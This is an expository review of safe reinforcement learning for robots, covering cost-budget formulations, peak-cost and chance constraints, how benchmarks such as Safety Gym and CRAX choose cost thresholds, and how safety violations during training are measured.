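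A joint chance constraint ignores how the robot behaves in episodes where it fails, so a controller can gain by failing on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) simulated 1,000 runs of a standard joint chance-constrained controller in each of several environments. In the simplest, its control objective averaged 0.96 on unsafe runs and 16.38 on safe ones, where lower is better. Because violating the constraint made it much easier to score well, the controller used the failure probability it was allowed. The paper's alternative optimises performance only on runs that stay safe. This raised the average on unsafe runs to 6.85 and left the average on safe runs almost unchanged at 16.23, cutting the advantage of failing from about 15.4 to 9.4. The averages imply that both controllers violated the constraint in roughly 40 per cent of runs, so the change prevented few failures.

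### Carrying the remaining budget

An almost-sure limit on total cost seems hard to learn, because a policy normally chooses its input from the current state, and the state doesn't include the cost so far. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add that information. They treat d as a budget and give the policy an extra state variable z, the amount left:

z₀ = d and z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ,

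where γ is the discount factor for cost. With γ = 1, z is simply d minus the cost so far. Suppose d is 25 and each shortcut through a hazard costs 10. After two shortcuts z is 5, and a third would take it to −5. A policy that sees z can take two shortcuts and then go around. A policy that sees only its position has to treat every crossing alike. (With γ below 1, the division makes an unspent budget grow, from 25 to 25.25 in one step at γ = 0.99, because later violations count for less.)

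Since costs are never negative, the total can't come back down once it exceeds d. The total therefore stays within d exactly when z is at least zero at every step. The requirement on the whole episode becomes an every-step bound on the enlarged state, which places it in Level III.

To enforce the bound, Sootla and colleagues replace the policy's normal reward with a fixed penalty at every step once z is negative. They prove that with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy stays within budget with probability one if its control objective is finite. Any ordinary learning method can then train a policy in the modified environment.

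A program can't use an infinite penalty, so implementations only approximate the theorem. On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget. At penalties of 10,000 and 100,000, the number rose part of the way back, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

The method was compared with two that limit expected cost: a Lagrangian version of TRPO, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which builds the cost limit into each TRPO update. On the double pendulum, both met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely between episodes. Both had learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and safety from others, much like policy 2. TRPO with the remaining budget kept its costs within the limit and performed best overall.

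On Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 20, the results were more mixed. The budget method exceeded the limit in only a few episodes, while Lagrangian TRPO and CPO regularly exceeded it but earned more reward on average. The researchers had set the budget to the average cost of plain TRPO, so a policy that ignored safety already met the limit on average. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO, which constrain expected cost, therefore had little to correct.

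The experiments used five random seeds and generally tested each policy on 100 episodes. These tests can't establish that a policy stays within budget with probability one, since a policy that goes over budget in 3 per cent of episodes has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 without doing so.

With the penalty but without z in its observations, the double pendulum policy left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. Removing z made little difference in a simpler pendulum task, because every episode started from nearly the same position and the budget ran down in nearly the same way. Including z also lets one policy work with several budgets. Policies trained with budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100 worked at budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining.

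The method doesn't prevent violations during training, and Sootla and colleagues didn't test it with several constraints at once. A policy can also stay within budget without avoiding hazards. With d at 25, policy 1 is fully compliant despite its violations, which only a budget of zero would rule out.

**Conditional value at risk**, the average cost of the worst episodes, falls between the average and the almost-sure limit. Over the worst 5 per cent of episodes, policy 1 averages 25 and policy 2 averages 500, because half of policy 2's worst episodes cost 1,000 and half cost nothing. Sootla and colleagues tested a version focused on the worst 1 per cent. It failed on a robot-arm task and was fairly competitive on Safety Gym, though a significant number of episodes still exceeded the limit.

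The remaining budget can also support a chance constraint. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives the policy the same kind of variable but allows the budget to fall below zero with at most a chosen probability. The method tests each candidate policy on fresh episodes and accepts it only if a cautious upper estimate of that probability is low enough. Otherwise, it returns "unresolved".

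### Which formulations are really equivalent

Wachi and colleagues argue in their survey that formulations 4 and 7 are the most general. They say a researcher can rewrite 1 and 2 as 4, and 5 and 6 as 7, so an algorithm for the general problem would also cover the others. Their claim holds up better for 7 than for 4.

Rewriting formulation 5 as formulation 7 uses the budget construction again. The total cost stays within d exactly when the cost at each step is no more than the remaining budget. This limit varies between episodes, but the robot can calculate it at every step from the costs it has already incurred. The rewriting therefore works as long as formulation 7 allows limits that depend on the episode's history.

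The survey applies the same argument to expected cost. For any one policy, the expected total is within d exactly when the expected cost at each step is no more than the expected budget left. But the expected budget left depends on the policy, while Formulation 4 requires limits that are fixed before a policy is chosen.

A two-step episode shows that this matters. At each step, whatever it did before, the robot can dip into a hazard at a cost of 1 or stay out at no cost, and the limit on the total cost is 1. A policy called Early dips in only at step 1, Late only at step 2, and Both at each step. Early and Late meet the limit, while Both has a total cost of 2 and fails. Fixed limits on each step can't reproduce this result, because they must allow a dip at step 1 to accept Early and a dip at step 2 to accept Late, and so they also accept Both. Changing the cost function doesn't help, because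 Both does the same thing as Early at step 1 and the same thing as Late at step 2, and both of those policies have to pass. In the survey's conversion, the limit at step 2 is 0 for Early and 1 for Late, so an algorithm can't be given a single set of limits.

A designer can still divide the budget in advance, for example into 0.025 for each of 1,000 steps. Any policy that meets those limits also meets the threshold of 25. But some policies that meet the threshold exceed the per-step limits, including a version of policy 1 that always crosses the hazard at the same time.

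*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) claims that a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can be converted into an every-step constraint that holds with probability one. The proof defines a new cost, equal to the probability that the policy is in an unsafe state at that step, and compares it with the expected budget left. Both are fixed numbers for a given policy, so "with probability one" adds nothing. Policy 2 satisfies the converted constraint because its new cost is 0.025 at every step, while the limit starts at 25 and never falls much below 0.025. It still spends 2.5 per cent of its episodes inside the hazard. The paper also excludes typical expected-cost problems from its general formulation, although the expected number of unsafe steps is itself an expected cost with a binary signal.

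The survey also states that formulation 4 is a conservative approximation of the joint chance constraint, but its proof, which uses Boole's inequality, only goes as far as formulation 2. The remaining step is that if the limits on the chance of a violation at each step add up to 0.05, the expected number of violations is at most 0.05, and therefore the chance of any violation is too.

### Peak cost

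A limit on the peak suits dangers where one large violation is worse than many small ones. In the earlier speeding example, robot A exceeded its limit by 0.05 m/s for 100 steps and robot B by 2 m/s for 10 steps. With a hinge cost, their peak costs are 0.05 and 2, regardless of how long they speed.

Learning methods usually work with sums, but the peak cost can be written as a sum. *MDPO* (2026), a method for robot hands, records the highest cost so far and counts only increases in it. If the costs are 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the increases are 0.3, 0, 0.2 and 0, which add up to the peak of 0.5. The method limits both this sum and the ordinary total cost, so it restricts the worst moment and the overall amount of unsafe behaviour.

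Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a strict limit: no state that the policy can reach may have a cost above b. That is hard to check, so they train on an estimate V of the peak still to come. For an episode of limited length it is

V(s) = max{c(s), E[V(next state)]}.

The estimate takes the average before the maximum, so it can be low even when a rare outcome has a high cost. Suppose a robot's only possible cost is from a collision at the next step, which has a 2.5 per cent chance of happening and a cost of 10. The estimated peak is 0.25, which meets a limit of 2, although one episode in 40 has a peak of 10. The estimate matches the strict limit only when nothing is random.

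The paper's main theoretical result is that a Lagrangian method can fail on this problem even with the best possible penalty weight. In its example, the robot repeatedly chooses between "stop", which gives a reward of 4 at no cost and ends the episode, and "continue", which gives a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5. The reward discount is 0.9 and the limit on the expected peak cost is 0.4. A policy that stops with probability p at every step has an expected peak cost of (1 − p)/2, so p must be at least 0.2. The best such policy has p = 0.2 and earns about 25.7, but no penalty weight leads to it. Below a weight of 152, the highest-scoring policy never stops and breaks the limit, and above 152 it stops at once and earns only 4.

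The difficulty arises because the policy can't base its choices on the highest cost so far. After one "continue" the peak is 0.5, and continuing again doesn't raise it. A policy with memory could stop with probability 0.2 at the first step and otherwise continue forever. Its expected peak would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which meets the limit, and its expected return would be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 80 = 64.8, the same value the Lagrangian calculation gives. In this example, adding the highest cost so far to the state closes the gap, just as adding the remaining budget does for a limit on total cost.

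Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instead use a training objective that improves the reward while the estimated peak is acceptable and reduces the peak when it isn't. They also vary gravity during training, so that the policy learns to cope with an inaccurate simulator. On a cart-pole with stronger variations in gravity at test time, their policy had a peak cost of zero, while a Lagrangian policy trained under normal gravity exceeded the limit. A third policy, trained with the new objective under normal gravity, also stayed below the limit, which suggests that the objective itself helped.

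The peak limits in these tests let the robots exceed the stated boundaries. The cart is supposed to stay within 1 unit of the centre, and outside that range its cost equals its distance from the centre. The peak limit on this cost is 2, so the cart can go twice as far as the boundary and still comply. In a second task, a running robot incurs a cost when any joint's torque exceeds 0.5, and the peak limit on that cost is 0.1. The new method stayed below this limit under altered gravity and earned the most reward. Because torque is an input, the simulator could also have enforced the limit by clipping torque at 0.6.

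### Probabilistic safety on a humanoid and a drone

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) tried to limit the chance of any violation in an episode for two real robots, the Unitree G1 humanoid and the small Crazyflie quadrotor. They trained the policies in simulation with five random seeds per task. Episodes lasted 10 seconds, or 500 steps for the humanoid and 1,000 for the quadrotor.

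| Task | Requirement | Allowed chance of violation | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, limited roll and pitch, centre of pressure within the feet's support area | 10% | 520 million |
| Squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 10% | 590 million |
| Crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% | 790 million |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 5% | 790 million |

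The method acts as a safety filter on PPO's policy updates. It applies an update unchanged if the update satisfies the estimated constraint, and otherwise substitutes the closest update that does.

Training directly on the chance constraint tended to stall. The researchers suggest that the signal, a single yes or no per episode, was too sparse. They therefore used a cost based on Boole's inequality. For the humanoid, each unsafe step adds 0.9998 to the total and each safe step subtracts up to 0.0002, with less subtracted near the boundary. The expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this keeps the expected number of unsafe steps per episode at or below 0.1, so the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most 10 per cent.

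The experiments used discounting, with a factor of 0.99, because it worked better in practice. The paper gives a formula for how much discounting weakens the guarantee. For 500 steps and a target of 10 per cent, the formula gives an upper limit of about 3 on the probability of a violation, and for the drone the limit is more than 100. Neither limit excludes anything, because a probability can't exceed 1. As written, the discounted constraint would allow a humanoid to break its limits on the last step of every episode if it stayed well within them for the first 499, because the last step has a weight of 0.0066. The training program estimates the constraint from short segments that can begin anywhere in an episode, so it gives late violations more weight than the constraint as written does, but the guarantee doesn't cover that estimate.

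The evidence for safety is therefore the share of simulated episodes with at least one violation. In walking, the method had far fewer such episodes than plain PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. In squatting, it beat CPO on both safety and reward, and it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian at a very similar reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well when the researchers chose the right weight, but that weight varied greatly between tasks. For the drone, plain PPO had more violations even though it already included penalties for getting too close to obstacles, and raising those penalties made its training unstable.

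Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet some assumptions of their theory. One is that each update uses a minimum number of episodes, which grows with the number of parameters in the policy. The squatting and crawling policies have more than 160,000 parameters, and training used 4,096 simulated robots at a time.

The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. The Crazyflie avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These demonstrations did not include a violation rate over repeated flights, so they do not show whether the real drone meets the 5 per cent training target.

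## Choosing the cost threshold

An expected-cost constraint needs a threshold d, and the simulator usually doesn't supply one. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues call d a hyperparameter, a setting that the system's human designer chooses before training starts.

In their own experiments, they set the cost threshold d to 25 for every robot and task, which allows violations on an average of 2.5 per cent of the steps in their 1,000-step episodes. They gave no reason for choosing 25 over 10 or 50.

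### How 25 spread

Ji and colleagues define the thresholds as part of the decision problem, alongside the cost functions, so under their definition changing d changes the task. Later researchers often kept Safety Gym's threshold. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) give 25 as the usual threshold for Safety-Gymnasium, and Tomilin and colleagues use it for every task in CRAX.

CRAX's episodes vary in length, however, so the same threshold of 25 allows very different shares of unsafe time. The last column is based on a cost of 1 for each violating step, but some of CRAX's cost formulas give other values.

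| CRAX tasks | Steps per episode | Share of steps that 25 allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 200 | 12.5% |
| Lift | 500 | 5% |
| Goal, Circle, Height | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Push, Pathway, Velocity | 2,000 | 1.25% |

To keep Safety Gym's 2.5 per cent, the thresholds would have to be 5, 12.5, 25 and 50. That would change some results. On the first level of Reach, every method's final cost was above 5, so none would pass. In Velocity, the method CRPO would benefit. It improves reward while the estimated cost is within the threshold and reduces cost otherwise. Its humanoid ended with costs of 29.0, 30.0 and 36.3 on the three levels, so it failed all of them at 25. At 50, the same policies would have won all three. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because the other methods would also have earned more if they had trained with a threshold of 50.)

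Whether to fix the total or the share depends on what an episode represents. If it is one delivery, the owner may care about collisions per delivery, however long each one takes. If it is an arbitrary stretch of continuous work, the share makes more sense.

When CRAX's learning methods adjust their penalties, they also convert the total into a limit per step by dividing d by the full episode length. In Velocity, this limit is 0.0125. A humanoid that averages 0.0125 per step but falls at step 500 ends with a total of 6.25, so the limit is effectively tighter for robots that fall. This may be why PPO-Lagrangian finished the first level of Velocity with a cost of 12.0, compared with 24.9 in Goal, where the robot is a sphere that can't fall.

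### Binding and non-binding thresholds

A cost threshold is binding if a policy trained without regard to safety would exceed it. Otherwise, it is non-binding, and a method that ignores it can still satisfy it.

Plain PPO, which has no safety mechanism, wins the easiest level of CRAX's Humanoid Height task. Its average cost of 20.2 is below the threshold of 25, so it counts as safe, and its reward of 5,230 is the highest of the eight methods tested. PPO's only other win among CRAX's 24 combinations of task and level is on the second level of Walker Pathway, where its cost is 21.8.

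Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that when the threshold isn't binding, methods differ only in reward. On the easiest Humanoid Height task, a designer who accepts a cost of 25 gains nothing from PPO-Lagrangian's reduction of the cost from 20.2 to 6.4, and loses almost half the reward, since PPO-Lagrangian earned only 2,793. A reader who looks only at costs could still wrongly prefer PPO-Lagrangian because it seems much safer.

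Whether a threshold binds also depends on how the unconstrained policy was trained. On the same task, soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning method that reuses old experience, exceeded the cost threshold of 25 when trained without a constraint. Results from a single method can also vary. The three levels of Humanoid Height differ mainly in the height limit, which plain PPO never uses, so its rewards should be about the same, but they were 5,230, 3,532 and 3,868. Checking whether a threshold binds is therefore safer with several unconstrained methods and repeated runs, especially when the cost is as close to the threshold as 20.2 is to 25.

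A designer can make a threshold bind by lowering it or by making the constraint itself stricter. For example, when the height limit falls from 1.30 m to 1.15 m on the second level, PPO's cost rises to 52.1.

### Passing at 24.9 and failing at 25.1

CRAX counts a policy as safe only if its average cost is strictly below 25. Training algorithms control cost in different ways. FOCOPS limits how far the policy can move in each update while bounding its expected cost, and P3O raises a penalty on cost while the policy is over the threshold.

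| Method | Reward | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | Fail |
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | Fail |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | Pass, and wins |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | Fail |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 27.1 | 10.2 | Pass |

FOCOPS earned 8 per cent more reward than PPO-Lagrangian with only 0.2 more cost per episode, yet it is classed as unsafe along with plain PPO, whose cost was four times the threshold. In tuning runs on this task, FOCOPS's cost ranged from 24.8 to 25.2 depending on the settings, so it met the threshold with some settings and exceeded it with others, though its behaviour changed little.

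Results often narrowly exceed the threshold because a good method uses most of the cost it is allowed. If it targets an average cost of 25, some results will be slightly higher by chance. Across CRAX's 24 cases, 12 failing results had costs between 25 and 26.

The cost threshold for counting a method as safe affects the main ranking. By Tomilin and colleagues' count, P3O had the highest reward of any safe method in 8 cases, FOCOPS in 6, CRPO in 3, PPO and PPO-Lagrangian in 2 each, and three other methods in 1 each. Raising the threshold from 25 to 26 would change the winner in three cases. P3O would still lead with 8 wins, while FOCOPS and CRPO would have 5 each and PPO-Lagrangian would have 1.

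Ray and colleagues also rank every policy that fails the constraint below every policy that passes. But when they average over environments, they accept a violation that is "within noise of zero". A designer who needs the limit strictly met can train with a slightly lower threshold, such as 24 when the test threshold is 25.

### Thresholds of 15, 25 and 35

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost thresholds of 15, 25 and 35. The algorithm adapted to each threshold. Reward fell considerably more when the threshold was lowered from 25 to 15 than it rose when the threshold was raised from 25 to 35.

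The direction of this result follows from arithmetic. Suppose a designer has the best policy for a threshold of 15 and the best for 35, and flips a coin before each episode to choose between them. The average cost is at most 25, and the average reward is halfway between those of the two policies. The best policy for 25 must do at least as well as this mixture, so lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 loses at least as much reward as raising it to 35 gains. The argument applies to ideal policies under an expected-cost constraint, and only an experiment can show how large the loss is.

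A Lagrangian method estimates this loss as it trains. In the ideal case, its penalty weight λ settles at the extra reward that one more unit of allowed cost would bring, which was 0.2 in the earlier shortcut example. If researchers published the final λ, readers could judge how sensitive the reward is to small changes in d.

Because the test covered only one method, it can't show whether the ranking of methods depends on the threshold.

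### Speed limits set relative to the robot

A designer can also keep d fixed and change the constraint. For example, CRAX's Velocity task has speed limits of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 times a baseline, which Tomilin and colleagues describe as the speed an unconstrained robot of the same type reaches. For the humanoid, these limits are 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 m/s.

The real baseline seems to be lower. The ant's easiest limit is 2.62 m/s, the same as in Safety-Gymnasium, which sets limits at half the robot's top speed after training. The humanoid's results also suggest a lower baseline. Its cost with plain PPO was 1,153 in episodes of at most 2,000 steps, so if each step over the limit added 1 to the cost, the humanoid exceeded the easiest limit more than half the time. If the other robots' limits were set like the ant's, CRAX's three levels are closer to 50, 38 and 25 per cent of top speed.

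As the limit tightened, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the humanoid fell from 2,443 to 1,594 and then 844, while its cost stayed below 15. PPO-Lagrangian performed best at the loosest limit, P3O at the middle one, and PPO-PID, a Lagrangian variant designed to reduce swings in the penalty, at the tightest.

Relative limits make it likely that every robot faces a real restriction, but they don't correspond to any particular danger. At 1 m/s, CRAX's one-legged hopper is over its easiest limit of 0.74 m/s, while the ant is far below its easiest limit. The hopper has a lower limit because it is slower, and if someone trained it to run faster, the same rule would give it a higher limit.

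### One threshold for six tasks

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) set the cost threshold separately for each Safety-Gymnasium task, using 5 for three running tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They argue that a single threshold would be too loose to matter on easy tasks and too tight to meet on hard ones.

To test this, they repeated the experiment with a cost threshold of 20 on all six tasks. PPO-Lagrangian had access to the true costs. The other three methods, including the researchers' own PbCRL, inferred the constraint from feedback on recorded behaviour. Each cell gives the reward, with the cost in brackets.

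| Method | Push, d = 35 | Push, d = 20 | Button, d = 40 | Button, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.77 (36.2) | 1.81 (19.8) | 8.96 (38.3) | 2.62 (18.5) |
| PbCRL | 3.20 (34.9) | 1.77 (20.7) | 8.73 (37.5) | 1.78 (19.1) |
| RLSF | 1.07 (20.1) | 0.73 (14.4) | −2.01 (4.3) | −2.73 (3.4) |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 (41.9) | 1.90 (28.2) | 9.01 (50.8) | 1.97 (25.7) |

Li and colleagues conclude that the uniform threshold makes the methods' capabilities indistinguishable on Push and Button. This is largely true of the rewards, which on Push were between 1.77 and 1.90 for three of the four methods. But the costs still distinguish PPO-BT, which exceeded the threshold by 8.2 on Push and 5.7 on Button, while the others were either below it or less than 1 above it. The low rewards also show that none of these methods does either task well within a threshold of 20, which is useful to a designer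 whose application requires that threshold.

The results from the running tasks don't support the other half of the argument. Raising the threshold from 5 to 20 increased PPO-Lagrangian's cost to about 20 on all three tasks, so the looser threshold still restricted it. Allowing more violations raised rewards by only 7, 1 and 6 per cent, which is a reason to prefer the tighter threshold for these tasks.

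Researchers also differ on whether an average cost slightly above the threshold satisfies the constraint. With the task-specific thresholds, PPO-Lagrangian slightly exceeded the limit on three of the six tasks, including Goal, where its average cost was 20.7. Li and colleagues still describe it as satisfying the constraints, but it would have failed all three tasks under CRAX's rule.

### A threshold of zero

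Wagner and colleagues argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so a positive threshold is wrong when a violation means a crash. They accept positive thresholds for gradual harms such as wear or battery use. They also object that researchers often choose the threshold d to help training, which confuses what the robot must do with what helps a particular algorithm learn.

The SB-TRPO method has no cost threshold. At each update, it estimates the largest cost reduction that a small change to the policy could achieve. It then requires a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75 per cent in the main tests, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward.

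They compared it with ten existing methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks and set the cost threshold of every existing method to zero. They measured the share of episodes without any violation and the "safe reward", the average reward when episodes with a violation count as zero.

With the threshold set to zero, the ten methods' average costs on Point Goal still ranged from 8.7 to 110. SB-TRPO had a violation in 32 per cent of episodes, but its average cost of 18 would have met a threshold of 25. C-TRPO had the most violation-free episodes, at 88 per cent, but its safe reward was negative.

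A zero threshold also causes a problem for Lagrangian methods. Cost can never fall below zero, so the penalty can never decrease. If the penalty grows too high, the policy becomes overly cautious and cannot recover. The comparison therefore tests most existing methods outside the conditions they were designed for.

Wagner and colleagues reran four of these algorithms with a threshold of 15: CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and C-TRPO. TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO use adaptive penalties, and C-TRPO is designed to keep the policy safe after each update. The table gives the safe reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes without a violation.

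| Method | Point Goal, d = 0 | Point Goal, d = 15 | Car Circle, d = 0 | Car Circle, d = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 (79%) | −0.18 (82%) | 11 (81%) | 6.8 (44%) |
| CPO | −1.3 (86%) | 0.29 (69%) | 0.96 (99%) | 8.3 (54%) |
| RCPO | −0.01 (85%) | 1.0 (71%) | 10 (90%) | 9.4 (61%) |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 (88%) | 1.2 (66%) | 0.54 (97%) | 11 (69%) |
| SB-TRPO (no threshold) | 1.6 (68%) | 1.6 (68%) | 7.5 (99%) | 7.5 (99%) |

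On Point Goal, C-TRPO has the lowest safe reward of the five methods at a cost threshold of zero. At a threshold of 15, it is close to SB-TRPO on both measures, and the remaining gap is within the variation between training runs. SB-TRPO's large advantage on this task depends on giving the other methods a threshold of zero.

Wagner and colleagues say that on easier tasks such as Car Circle, the looser threshold made the existing methods less safe without substantially improving their rewards. This was true of TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO on Car Circle, but CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11. The description fits the Swimmer Velocity task better, where CPO completed 99 per cent of its episodes without a violation at a threshold of zero and almost none at a threshold of 15, and its safe reward stayed near zero.

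### Where a threshold should come from

Both groups observe that some tasks are much harder to do safely than others. Wagner and colleagues estimate that methods must incur a cost of about 17 to make learning progress on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Point Push and well below 1 on the speed and circle tasks. They see this as a reason to abandon positive thresholds, while Li and colleagues respond to similar differences by favoring a separate one for each task.

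Task-specific thresholds are reasonable for comparing learning methods because they put each task in a range where methods have to trade reward against cost and some succeed. Researchers should set these thresholds before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could choose values that favour their own method. A shared threshold such as 25 prevents this, and it makes papers easier to compare if their episodes and cost signals also match.

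Neither kind of threshold shows that a robot is safe enough to use. A threshold of 40 on Button reflects how hard the task is for current methods, not a finding that collisions at that cost are harmless. If methods improve, the threshold will probably fall, even though the collisions are no more dangerous.

An externally justified threshold is derived from the application's requirements. Suppose a motor wears out after 10,000 seconds above its rated speed, and its owner wants it to last for 20,000 trips. Each trip can then average half a second above that speed, so the threshold is 25 steps of 0.02 seconds. Now suppose a warehouse accepts one broken vase per 1,000 trips, and the robot touches a vase for five steps when it breaks one. The threshold is then 5/1,000, or 0.005 steps per trip, so the motor's threshold of 25 would be 5,000 times too high.

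None of the benchmarks discussed here derives its threshold this way, and a general-purpose environment can't easily do so, because the same circle on the floor could represent a puddle or a stairwell. If it represents a stairwell, the natural threshold is zero. But current methods often can't reach zero on the harder tasks, so a pass-or-fail test would give them all the same result. Graded measures, such as the share of episodes without violations, are more useful for those tasks.

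### Reporting a curve instead of a point

Researchers can avoid relying on one threshold by training each method at several and plotting reward against cost. Wagner and colleagues did something similar for SB-TRPO by varying the required fraction of the cost reduction from 0.6 to 0.9. The results fell close to a straight line, with more reward at one end and more violation-free episodes at the other. Most existing methods fell below the line, but the plot shows each at only one setting.

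The extra training is practical on fast simulators. In CRAX, one PPO run of 500 million steps on the Reach task takes about 13 minutes on a single graphics processor. Five thresholds with ten runs each would take about 11 hours.

The plot's horizontal axis should show the cost each policy actually incurred, because methods often miss their thresholds. For example, PPO-Lagrangian incurred a cost of 12.0 on Humanoid Velocity with a threshold of 25, so its result belongs at 12. A reader whose application allows a cost of 5 can then compare the methods at 5. The plot also shows where the threshold stops binding, since raising it past that point no longer increases the reward.

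## Measuring violations in training and in testing

A cost threshold usually applies to the finished policy. The robot may have violated the constraint thousands of times during training, and a table of final results doesn't include those violations.

Whether safety violations during training matter depends on where the robot learns. If it trains entirely in a simulator, its early crashes waste only computing time. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move to real robots, because things like human behaviour are hard to simulate, so they wanted researchers to measure safety during learning as well as after it.

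A final policy is safe if its average cost is within the threshold d when training ends. A learning process is safe if every policy the robot uses during training also meets that limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* writes this second requirement as J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n, where πₙ is the policy used in episode n and J_c is its expected total cost. Even the first policy has to comply, so the method needs some prior knowledge of the robot. In a test on a remote-controlled race car, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with tyres, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact. The researchers first collected 25,000 steps of real driving with a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes, in three separate runs, and stayed within the limit throughout.

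### Five measures and two training runs

Suppose two robots each train for ten episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a threshold of 25. In run A, the first three episodes have costs of 100, 60 and 40, and the other seven have a cost of 20 each. In run B, the third episode has a cost of 300, the last two have a cost of 20 each, and the rest have zero cost.

In the table, N is the number of training episodes, Cᵢ is the total cost of episode i, and S is the total number of steps. The last two episodes stand in for a test of the final policy.

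| Measure | Formula | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final episodic cost | Average total cost of the final policy's episodes | 20 | 20 |
| Cost rate | (C₁ + … + C_N)/S | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Cumulative excess | Average over training of max(0, Cᵢ − d)/d | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Time in violation | Steps with a positive cost/S | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Episodes with any violation | Episodes with Cᵢ > 0/N | 100% | 30% |

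Both runs have the same final cost and the same cost rate. Time in violation equals the cost rate here because the cost is binary, but the two would differ with a hinge cost. The cumulative excess, which Tomilin and colleagues use in CRAX, counts only the cost above the threshold. Run B's cumulative excess is more than twice run A's because its one very bad episode exceeds the threshold by more than run A's three bad episodes combined.

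Which run was safer depends on how many unsafe steps the robot can survive. If a single unsafe step destroys it, run A loses ten robots and run B loses three. If it can survive up to 100 per episode, run A loses none and run B loses one.

The cumulative excess also depends on how many episodes are averaged before the cost is compared with the threshold. If all ten are averaged first, both runs have a cost of 34 and an excess of 9/25, or 0.36. Tomilin and colleagues record costs once every million steps, which is 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so a single disastrous episode would barely change the recorded cost. The formula also fails when the threshold d is zero, because it divides by d. Zhao and colleagues, who set the target cost to zero in GUARD, report the cost rate alongside the final cost.

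Papers use the term "violation rate" for several of these quantities. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the share of steps with a positive cost. In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), it is the share of test episodes with any violation. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), it is the share of episodes whose total cost exceeds the threshold. For run A, these definitions give 3.4, 100 and 30 per cent. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead reports the share of policies that were safe, which would be about 70 per cent for run A if each episode's cost were typical of its policy.

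*CSPO* (2026) measures the share of training epochs (rounds of data collection) whose average cost exceeds the threshold, but only after the first 30 per cent of training. If each episode is one epoch, both runs score zero, because they exceeded the threshold only in the first three episodes. The measure describes how stable a method is once it has settled, but leaves out the period when a new robot is most likely to do damage. *CSPO* also measures how long a method takes to get back under the threshold, which is three episodes for run A and one for run B.

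The ADRC paper reports the violation rate along with the average excess in the episodes that went over the threshold. Run B went over the threshold less often than run A, but its average excess was much larger, at 275 compared with 41.7.

### Safety Gym's case for the cost rate

Before Safety Gym, some researchers compared learning curves by eye and preferred methods whose cost had fewer or smaller spikes. Others counted how often the robot entered an unsafe state during training. Ray and colleagues recommended using a measure that covers all of training and chose the cost rate, though they called the choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial".

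Their main argument is that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events. The cost rate is also easier to interpret than the total cost, and it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. It includes cost below the threshold, which they prefer because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. It is also easy to compare with the threshold, because multiplying it by the episode length gives the average cost of a training episode. For runs A and B, this average is 0.034 × 1,000 = 34, which is above the threshold of 25 even though both runs ended at 20.

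Ray and colleagues concede that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the steady one is clearly preferable. They also concede that a very long run can average away early harm. If a robot has 1,000 unsafe steps in its first 10,000 and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001 by the millionth step, even though the early damage hasn't changed. Reporting the total cost as well would keep that damage visible.

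Some methods can't reduce the cost rate very far. A method that has neither a model of the robot nor a record of past experience must keep causing unsafe events to learn about them.

### The 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues compared five methods on Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks. To average over tasks, they divided each method's return (its total reward per episode) and its cost rate by PPO's on the same task. For the final cost, they compared only the excess over the threshold:

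normalised violation = max(0, J_c − 25)/(PPO's J_c − 25).

If PPO has a cost of 100 on some task, a method with a cost of 40 scores 15/75, or 0.2.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
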